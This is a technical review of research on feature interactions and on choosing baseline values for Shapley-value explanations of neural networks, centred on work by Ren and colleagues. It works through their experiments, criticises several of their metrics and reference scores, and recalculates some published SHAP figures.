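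*Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tracks AND and OR interactions through training in networks for images, text and point clouds. Before training, interactions among a medium number of features dominated. Training first removed interactions among medium and large numbers of features and strengthened those among few features. It then added interactions among progressively more features, starting around the time the gap between test loss and training loss began to grow.

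This supports the view that sparsity comes from training and not from the architecture alone. Before training, the pattern is what one would expect from arbitrary outputs. Ren and colleagues sum the strength of all interactions of each size, and ten features form 252 sets of five but only ten sets of one. If the output for each subset of the ten features were random, the total strength would peak for interactions among six features.

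### Pairs of features in medium-sized contexts

In *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) ask a related question about pairs of features. They average a pair's second difference over all contexts of m other features. They call m the order of the interaction, but it is the number of features in the context, not the number that interact.

Deng and colleagues measured the strength of these averages in convolutional networks, transformers for images and text, point-cloud networks and perceptrons. In all of them, the strength was high when few or nearly all of the other features were present and low in between. This pattern appeared by the tenth pass through the training data and persisted. They conclude that networks have difficulty learning interactions that depend on medium-sized contexts.

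Their explanation is that such contexts are too varied. If training pushes the second differences in different contexts in unrelated directions, so that the gradients average to zero, the learning signal for contexts of size m is proportional to

(n − m − 1) / √C(n − 2, m).

With 12 features, the signal for contexts of five other features is about 3 percent as strong as the signal for empty contexts, and the signal for contexts of all ten other features is 9 percent as strong.

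The measure itself can produce a U-shaped curve without any learning. There are 252 contexts of five features but only one empty and one full context. In a table of random outputs, the second differences in different contexts are independent, so averaging 252 of them shrinks the typical result by a factor of about 16. A U-shaped curve therefore doesn't show on its own that medium-sized contexts are hard to learn. The close match between theory and measurement is also less impressive than it looks, because Deng and colleagues replaced n in the formula with a much smaller "effective" number of features.

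Their training experiments are better evidence that context size matters. They added a penalty that discouraged networks from relying on interactions in large contexts. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10 photographs, this narrowed the gap between test and training loss from 0.58 to 0.38 but raised the training loss from 0.004 to 0.093. Penalising interactions in small contexts instead widened the gap to 0.76.

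### What the number of large dividends depends on

The number of large dividends depends on how one groups pixels or words into features. After merging, the dividend of a set of groups is the sum of the dividends of all original sets that include at least one feature from each of those groups and none from any other. Merging ten blue patches into two groups of five reduces the 1,023 dividends of their OR to three. Finding few large dividends for ten image parts therefore doesn't imply that there are few for the pixels. Ren and colleagues enlarged the marked parts of digits from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 pixels and still found sparse dividends, but this doesn't show whether dividends stay sparse with many more parts.

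In the language-model experiments, the features were ten meaningful words, and the other 20 or more words always stayed visible. If a feature interacts with one of these fixed words, the interaction looks like an independent effect of the feature. The researchers also discarded sentences whose score changed only slightly when the ten words were masked.

The result also depends on the threshold. Ren and colleagues set it relative to the largest dividend, so a single outlier can make the rest look negligible. If one dividend is 10 and a hundred others are 0.4, only the first exceeds 5 percent of the largest, although the others add up to 40. They argue that most dividends below the threshold are actually zero, because 2ᵏ terms are unlikely to cancel almost completely but not exactly. But they also report that the small dividends decline roughly exponentially, which suggests a gradual transition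 rather than a clear gap between large dividends and zeros.

A better test would drop the small dividends and check how well the rest predict the outputs on all masked inputs. Some published checks are weaker. One measure in the work on sparse concepts compares the retained dividends with the output on the full input only, so it would miss omitted dividends of 1 and −1, which cancel. Chen and colleagues compared outputs on all masked versions of a sentence, but included every interaction. Their method limits the error to 2 percent of the total change, which guaranteed a good match.

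The choice of output can have an even larger effect. Suppose a network's score is half the sum of ten inputs, all equal to 1, with a baseline of 0. The score has ten non-zero dividends, each equal to 0.5. The exponential of the score contains the same information, but 967 of its dividends exceed 5 percent of the largest.

Sparsity also depends on the baseline values, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge in their work on sparse concepts. For example, the product of ten inputs that all equal 1 has only one non-zero dividend when the baseline is 0, a dividend of 1 for all ten features together. When the baseline is −1, all 1,023 non-empty sets have non-zero dividends, and 386 of these exceed 5 percent of the largest in absolute value.

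## Choosing baseline values by the interactions they leave

Shapley's axioms don't supply a criterion for choosing baseline values, so a working one would be valuable. The number of interactions in a network's output depends on these values. In *Learning Baseline Values for Shapley Values*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2021) argue that the right baseline values are those that explain the network's outputs with the fewest interactions. The results below come from a later, longer version of the paper, *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values on a DNN?*

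### How a wrong baseline creates interactions

Suppose a network computes w·(x_p − 2)·(x_q − 3) and the input is (3, 4), so the output is w. The output is zero whenever x_p is 2 or x_q is 3. Ren and colleagues therefore regard 2 and 3 as the correct baseline values for x_p and x_q. The table compares these values with a baseline of 1 for both features.

| | Baseline (2, 3) | Baseline (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
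| v(∅) | 0 | 2w |
| v({p}) | 0 | −2w |
| v({q}) | 0 | −w |
| v({p,q}) | w | w |
| H({p}) | 0 | −4w |
| H({q}) | 0 | −3w |
| H({p,q}) | w | 6w |
| Shapley value of p | w/2 | −w |
| Shapley value of q | w/2 | 0 |

With the baseline (2, 3), the function has one interaction, and each feature gets half of it. With the baseline (1, 1), it has a constant of 2w, two independent effects and an interaction of 6w. The score of p changes sign, and q's score becomes zero.

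The same thing happens with longer products. Take w times the product of (xⱼ − δⱼ) over all features j in a set S, and write each factor as (xⱼ − bⱼ) + (bⱼ − δⱼ), where bⱼ is the baseline value. Multiplying out gives one term for each subset T of S:

H(T) = w · (the product of (xⱼ − bⱼ) over j in T) · (the product of (bⱼ − δⱼ) over j in S but not in T).

If bⱼ equals δⱼ, the last factor for j is zero, so every T without j has a dividend of zero. A subset T with a nonzero dividend can therefore omit only features whose baseline values are wrong. Ren and colleagues conclude that m wrong baseline values can turn one interaction into as many as 2ᵐ effects. If S has s features, C(m, k − s + m) of these effects involve exactly k features. All the false effects belong to subsets of S, so wrong baseline values mostly add effects that involve fewer features than the real interaction.

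One of their examples is the product x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅ with all inputs at 1. A baseline of 0 leaves a single interaction with value 1, while a baseline of 0.5 for every feature leaves 32 effects of 1/32 each, including the constant. But the Shapley values barely change, from 0.2 to 0.194 per feature, because the five features are interchangeable and the baseline output is only 1/32. In the two-feature example, four effects were enough to reverse a score, so the number of false interactions doesn't indicate how far off the scores are.

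The theorem covers a function with a single product. In a sum of products, one feature may need a different baseline in each. Ren and colleagues mention the function

(x₁ − 0.5)·(x₂ − 3)·(x₃ + 2) + (x₁ + 0.5)·(x₄ − 3)·(x₅ + 2) + x₆

and describe 0.5 and −0.5 as equivalent baseline values for x₁. With the best values for x₂ to x₅, both leave three interactions. But they don't give the same scores, as a calculation that is not in the paper shows. For x₁ = 1.5, x₂ = x₄ = 4 and x₃ = x₅ = −1, the Shapley value of x₁ is 2/3 with the baseline 0.5 and 4/3 with −0.5.

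### Comparing masks by the interactions that remain

To compare ways of masking, Ren and colleagues define a score R. They mask random parts of an input, compute the interactions of the result, and compare their total strength with that of the original:

R is the average over inputs of ( Σ|H(S)| on the masked input − Σ|H(S)| on white noise ) / Σ|H(S)| on the original input.

A mask should remove the interactions of the features it hides without creating new ones. Failing at either raises R, so a low R is taken as the sign of a good mask. The white-noise term accounts for the weak interactions that a network produces even from meaningless pixels. In one test, the average interaction strength was 5.53 on a normal image and 0.23 on noise.

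They measured R on 20 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, cutting each image into an 8 × 8 grid of squares. These are the results for CIFAR-10:

| Replacement for masked squares | R |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0.663 |
| Mean | 0.804 |
| Blurred image | 0.729 |
| Conditional samples | 0.403 |
| Learned baseline values | 0.121 |

The learned values also did best on MNIST. Conditional sampling, which replaces missing pixels with values that fit the visible ones, did well on CIFAR-10 but not on MNIST, where its R of 0.378 was higher than the 0.304 for simple means. Realistic replacements therefore don't always leave fewer interactions than a constant.

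A lower R is not always better, because the visible features should keep their effects. In the study room, the book has an effect of 3 and the three objects share an interaction of 2. Masking the lamp with a 0 removes the interaction and leaves the book's effect, so R is 3/5, ignoring noise. A replacement for the lamp that also stopped the network from recognising the visible book would lower R to 0. This example is not from the paper, but the problem affects any comparison based on R. Such a comparison also favours the learned values, because their training minimises much the same quantity that R measures.

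### Learning the values

Ren and colleagues would ideally choose the baseline b that minimises

Σ over all inputs x of the number of sets S with |H(S)| > τ,

where τ is a threshold below which they treat an effect as noise. Counting the effects takes 2ⁿ outputs for each input, so they use the theorem to find a cheaper target. Since a wrong baseline splits a large interaction into effects of smaller sets, they penalise the effects of sets with up to k features:

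L(b) = Σ over all inputs x of Σ over all S with |S| ≤ k of |H(S)|.

Even this sum has too many terms for an image. The last step replaces the dividends with marginal contributions. When feature i joins m other features, the change in the output is the sum of the dividends of all sets made up of i and some of those m. If m is small, only small interactions can enter the sum. This gives two losses that one can estimate by sampling:

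- The Shapley loss averages the marginal contributions of a feature over sets of the same size m, and penalises the absolute value of each average.
- The marginal loss penalises the absolute value of every marginal contribution separately.

If a feature raises the output by 1 in one context and lowers it by 1 in another of the same size, its Shapley loss is zero, but the marginal loss penalises both changes. Both losses cover context sizes m from 0 up to a limit, which was half the number of features for tabular data and a fifth for images.

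Gradient descent then adjusts the baseline values, using 100 sampled contexts for each size. On one graphics card, this took about an hour for a network with 12 input features trained on census data and just under four hours for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. Each network needs this adjustment only once. Computing Shapley values afterwards works as usual, with a single run of the network per masked input.

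### Functions with known baselines

Nobody knows the correct baseline of a photograph, so Ren and colleagues first tested the method on formulas. They generated 100 random functions of inputs that are 0 or 1, and added ten functions from a 2018 paper by Michael Tsang and colleagues. They counted a learned value as correct if it was closer to the true value than to the other possible value. They started the learning from 0, 0.5 and 1, and the starting point hardly affected the result.

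| Functions | Shapley loss | Marginal loss | Always guessing the lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random functions | 98.1–98.7% | 98.1% | 86% |
| Ten functions from 2018 | 88.5–91.8% | 86.9–91.8% | 67% |

The last column is a count from the lists of correct values in the paper's appendix, which shows 20 examples for the random functions. The method clearly does better than guessing, but its 98 percent is less impressive because 86 percent is possible without any learning.

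The test used 61 of the 92 input features in the ten published functions. Ren and colleagues left out features that act alone, because these have no interaction to reduce, and features that would need different baselines in different interactions. In a trained network, a pixel or word can easily take part in several interactions, so the test does not cover the case that matters most in practice.

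They determined the correct baseline values using the same principle as the method. The output of sigmoid(3x₁x₂ − 3x₃ − 1.5) exceeds 0.5 only if x₁ and x₂ are 1 and x₃ is 0. They call this rare state active and choose the baseline values that switch it off, which are 0 for x₁ and x₂ and 1 for x₃. The experiment therefore tests whether the optimisation finds the simplest description of a function, but it can't test whether that description represents absence correctly.

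One of the random functions contains sigmoid(3x₆ + 3x₇ + 3x₈ − 1.5), which exceeds 0.5 if at least one of the three inputs is 1. This is roughly an OR, and its rarest state is all three inputs at 0, so the appendix lists 1 as the correct baseline for each.

This choice gives an odd result when applied to text. Suppose, in an example not from the paper, that a classifier calls a review negative if it contains "dull" or "tedious", and that each input is 1 if the word appears and 0 if it doesn't. The output is 1 − (1 − dull)·(1 − tedious), a constant plus a single product, so by the theorem the correct baseline for each word is 1. The value that marks a word as present would then also represent its absence. A review with both words equals the baseline, so neither word gets any credit for the negative verdict. With a baseline of 0, each would get 1/2. A baseline of 1 gives the shorter description,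 but 0 is what most people mean by a missing word.

### Shapley values on simple formulas

The next test compared the Shapley values themselves on random formulas made of sums and products, such as 3.2x₁x₂ + 1.5x₃(x₄ − 1). A score counted as correct if it was within 0.01 of the reference score.

| Treatment of absent features | Correct scores |
|---|---|
| Zero | 82.88% |
| Mean | 72.63% |
| Marginal samples, as in SHAP | 81.25% |
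| Kernel SHAP | 33.88% |
| Conditional samples | 66.00% |
| Baselines proposed by Ren and colleagues | 100% |

The reference again comes from the simplicity principle. The formula above has two interactions, but multiplying out its second term gives 3.2x₁x₂ + 1.5x₃x₄ − 1.5x₃, which has three effects. Ren and colleagues cite Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation, and choose the first version. According to the appendix, the 100 percent result is for the optimal baseline values "defined in this paper". If these values define the reference, the result holds by construction.

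One published example supports this reading. The function is

−2.62x₁ − 5x₃ − 1.98x₆(x₄ − 0.94) + 1.15(x₅ − 0.91) − 4.23x₇

and every input is 1 except x₁, which is 0. The reference uses a baseline of 0.91 for x₅, but this feature acts alone. One could equally write its term as 1.15x₅ − 1.05, and the natural baseline would then seem to be 0. The two versions describe the same function and can't leave a network in different states. The first gives x₅ a score of 0.10 and the second 1.15, so here the reference depends on how somebody chose to write the formula.

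The same example shows a problem with the comparison to SHAP. The table lists the published scores and a recalculation of the SHAP scores that is not in the paper. The table leaves out x₂, which doesn't occur in the formula.

| Treatment of absent features | x₁ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | x₆ | x₇ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, also listed as the proposed method | 0 | −5 | −0.06 | 0.10 | −0.06 | −4.23 | −9.25 |
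| Zero | 0 | −5 | −0.99 | 1.15 | 0.87 | −4.23 | −8.20 |
| Mean | 1.31 | −2.50 | −0.74 | 0.58 | 0.19 | −2.11 | −3.27 |
| SHAP, as published | 0.014 | −0.011 | −0.003 | 0.003 | 0.001 | −0.010 | −0.006 |
| SHAP, recalculated | 1.83 | −1.50 | −0.50 | 0.35 | 0.05 | −1.27 | −1.04 |

Completeness requires the SHAP scores to sum to the output on this input (−9.25) minus the average output. If each input variable is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the average is −5.96 and the scores must sum to about −3.28. According to the appendix, however, each variable is 1 with probability 0.7, which makes the average −8.20 and the required sum −1.04. The published scores sum to −0.006, which matches neither value.

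Most of the published SHAP scores are close to the recalculated ones divided by 128. The scores for a second example in the appendix, which uses a different function, fit this factor even more closely, which suggests a scaling error. The published mean scores fit a probability of 0.5 rather than the stated 0.7.

The correct SHAP score for x₇ is −1.27. Ren and colleagues give −0.010, which is the correct score divided by 128, call it "obviously incorrect" and take it as a sign that SHAP is unreliable. The correct score is smaller in magnitude than the reference score of −4.23 because x₇ is already 1 in 70 percent of cases. If the same error entered the accuracy figures, the 81.25 percent for SHAP means little, because dividing by 128 pushes most scores to within 0.01 of zero. Those scores would count as correct wherever the reference score is zero and as wrong almost everywhere else.

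They also object that every other method gives x₆ a positive score even though its coefficient is −1.98. That coefficient multiplies (x₄ − 0.94), which can be positive or negative. Raising x₆ from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 0.12 if x₄ is 1 and raises it by 1.86 if x₄ is 0. We should therefore expect a positive average if x₄ is sometimes absent and absence is represented by 0.

### A decision tree for digits

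To test on images, Ren and colleagues built a simple classifier for MNIST. For each digit, it adds up the values of the pixels that are bright in the average image of that digit. It subtracts a threshold β from this sum f, multiplies the result by 40, and converts it to a probability with a sigmoid. They then attribute the log odds of the class to the pixels. They argue that all the bright pixels must be present for the digit to be recognised, so each should get an equal share of the log odds and every other pixel zero.

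By this standard, 96.84 percent of the scores with learned baselines were correct, compared with 92.99 percent for zero baselines, 92.93 percent for mean baselines and 93.37 percent for SHAP.

However, taking the log odds undoes the sigmoid and leaves 40·(f − β), a sum over pixels with no interactions. The correct Shapley value of a bright pixel is therefore 40 times the difference between its value and its baseline value, so it varies with the pixel's brightness. The reference scores are computed as if the sum were an AND. They also divide the whole output among the pixels without subtracting the output on the baseline, so they satisfy completeness only if the baseline output is zero.

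The appendix reports a second version of the classifier, which counts a pixel only if it is also bright in the image being classified. On this version, the four methods scored 90.86, 90.86, 90.82 and 90.87 percent, so the learned baselines no longer have an advantage. An explanation that scored every pixel zero might do just as well, since it would be correct on all the pixels outside the digit. For that, the digit would have to cover about 9 percent of the pixels, or roughly 70 out of 784, which is plausible for the centre of a pen stroke.

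### Real data and altered images

Real data has no reference score, so Ren and colleagues judge the explanations by whether they make sense. For a network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, the explanations computed with the learned baselines gave occupation more importance than marital status, which they call "somewhat consistent with our life experience". They regard the results of SHAP and of SAGE, a related method, as less reliable. In one case, SAGE gave a large positive score to a capital gain of zero, even though having no capital gain is a strange reason to predict a high income.

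For CIFAR-10, the learned baselines shifted the highest scores from the background to the object. Such explanations look reasonable, but a network may well use the background, or rely on marital status more than one would like. The learned baselines were at least stable, since starting from zero and from the mean led to similar values, except for a few features with more than one local minimum.

The last experiment uses adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to mislead a network. Earlier work by the same group found that these changes mainly add unusual interactions in large contexts. Ren and colleagues reason that if baseline values remove interactions, learning them starting from the altered image should lead back towards the original. The table gives the distance from the original image before and after learning.

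| Dataset and network | Altered image | Learned baseline |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 2.33 | 0.43 |
| MNIST, AlexNet | 2.53 | 1.15 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 1.19 | 1.11 |

The baseline moved most of the way back for LeNet but hardly at all for ResNet-20. The interpretation depends on which images were used to compute the loss. If the loss was computed on the altered image, it is zero at the start, because masking a feature with its own value changes nothing. If it was computed on the original image, it is zero once the baseline equals that image, so a recovery would be expected from the setup alone. We could learn something about the network only if the loss was computed on other images.

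### Where the criterion leads on simple models

The objective itself can be tested on models small enough to solve by hand. The calculations in this part are not in the paper.

In an additive model, such as f = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, every feature acts alone and has the effect wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ). The penalty for feature i is |wᵢ| times the sum of |xᵢ − bᵢ| over the data, which is smallest when bᵢ is the median of the feature's values. Both sampled losses give the same result. If five loan applicants have incomes of 20, 30, 40, 60 and 100 thousand dollars, the learned baseline is 40 thousand, whether income has a large or a small influence on the model. An applicant who earns 40 thousand then gets no credit for her income. The median is a reasonable point of comparison, but it is a property of the data, and setting income to the median does not mean that the network receives no signal from it.

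The original objective, which counts interactions, and the penalty that replaces it can favour different baselines. Suppose a network outputs desk·lamp, where each variable is 1 if the object is present and 0 if it is absent, and each object appears independently in 90 percent of scenes. With a baseline of 0, the only effect is the interaction in scenes with both objects, so the average is 0.81 effects per scene. With a baseline of 1, leaving aside the constant, scenes with both objects have no effects, scenes with one object have one, and scenes with neither have three, so the average is 0.21. The count favours a baseline of 1, which gives a desk and a lamp no credit in a scene that contains both, while the penalty on single features favours 0, where the penalty is zero. For the same network, the baseline favoured by the count switches from 0 to 1 when each object appears in more than 75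 percent of scenes.

A separate baseline for every input would make the objective useless, because each baseline could equal its input and all effects and scores would vanish. Sharing one baseline across a varied dataset prevents this, but the paper's definition of a constant baseline doesn't require sharing. Ren and colleagues count blurring as constant, although it gives different values for each image, so they mean only that the values stay the same for all subsets of one input.

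Their main objection to conditional sampling is that it breaks the linearity and dummy axioms. Learned baselines also break linearity if scores must add up across models. For example, if f = x₁x₂ and g = (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂), and the four possible inputs of 0s and 1s are equally common, the best baseline is (0, 0) for f and (1, 1) for g. The sum f + g equals 2(x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5) + 0.5, so its best baseline is (0.5, 0.5). For the input (1, 1), each feature gets 1/2 under f and 0 under g, so linearity requires 1/2 under f + g, but each feature gets only 1/4. Linearity holds for a fixed baseline, but a method that learns the baseline from the model can choose different baselines for f, g and f + g.

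### Absence or comparison

Ren and colleagues have good reason to look inside the network for a definition of absence that doesn't depend on a user's habits. A zero baseline is only a convention, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) illustrates with a linear model that takes height, weight and gender. Suppose the model adds 4 for women. If women are coded as 1 and men as 0, a zero baseline gives a woman a score of 4 for gender. If the coding is reversed and the model is adjusted to make the same predictions, her score is 0. A mean baseline gives her the same score under both codings. So does a baseline chosen by the number of interactions, because that number depends on the network's outputs and not on how the inputs are coded.

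The criterion also works well for the case that motivated it. If a network has learned an AND of several features, a baseline that switches it off gives a short description and divides the credit among the features the AND requires. A black or grey square is a poor stand-in for a missing patch if it triggers new patterns, and the method addresses this directly by looking for baseline values with weaker side effects. Ren and colleagues claim only that it alleviates the problem of unfamiliar inputs, and the masked images still don't look like photographs.

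The opposing view is that no baseline is correct in general, because each one defines a different question. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* notes that the baseline strongly influences the scores, that the criteria for choosing it can be unclear, and that a neutral, uninformative value may not exist. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the choice a useful part of the question. On this view, the scores of −w and 0 for w(x_p − 2)(x_q − 3) are as correct as w/2 and w/2. The first pair explains why the output is w rather than 2w, its value at the baseline (1, 1).

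This opposing view handles the disputed cases better. In another of the paper's examples, a function contains the term −4.52x₈, and x₈ is 0. Ren and colleagues say that x₈ should score zero because the term is zero. The mean baseline gives it a score of 2.26, because a value of 0 raises the output by that much compared with an average x₈ of 0.5. A doctor may want either score for a symptom that a patient doesn't have. But the opposing view gives little help to someone explaining an image, since few people want to compare an image with a grey square.

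Another criterion selects baseline values by the model's output instead of the interactions. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) argues that missingness is not well defined in machine learning and proposes a baseline with a neutral output. For example, if a bank approves loans above a score of 0.5, one could choose a baseline that scores 0.5. The attributions then add up to the applicant's score minus 0.5, so a positive total means approval. Many inputs score 0.5, so this criterion also needs further conditions to single one out.

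The choice of baseline remains open in later work. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) classes random, conditional and interventional replacements as suboptimal baselines. In *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)*, Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026) build a new attribution method for image classifiers on Baseline Shapley.

Users can also try several baselines. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) shows that SHAP scores with several baselines are the average of the scores for each one, so keeping the separate scores takes no extra computation. In the two-feature example, averaging over the baselines (2, 3) and (1, 1) gives −w/4 for p and w/4 for q. The separate scores for p, w/2 and −w, are more useful because they show that even the sign of p's contribution depends on the baseline.
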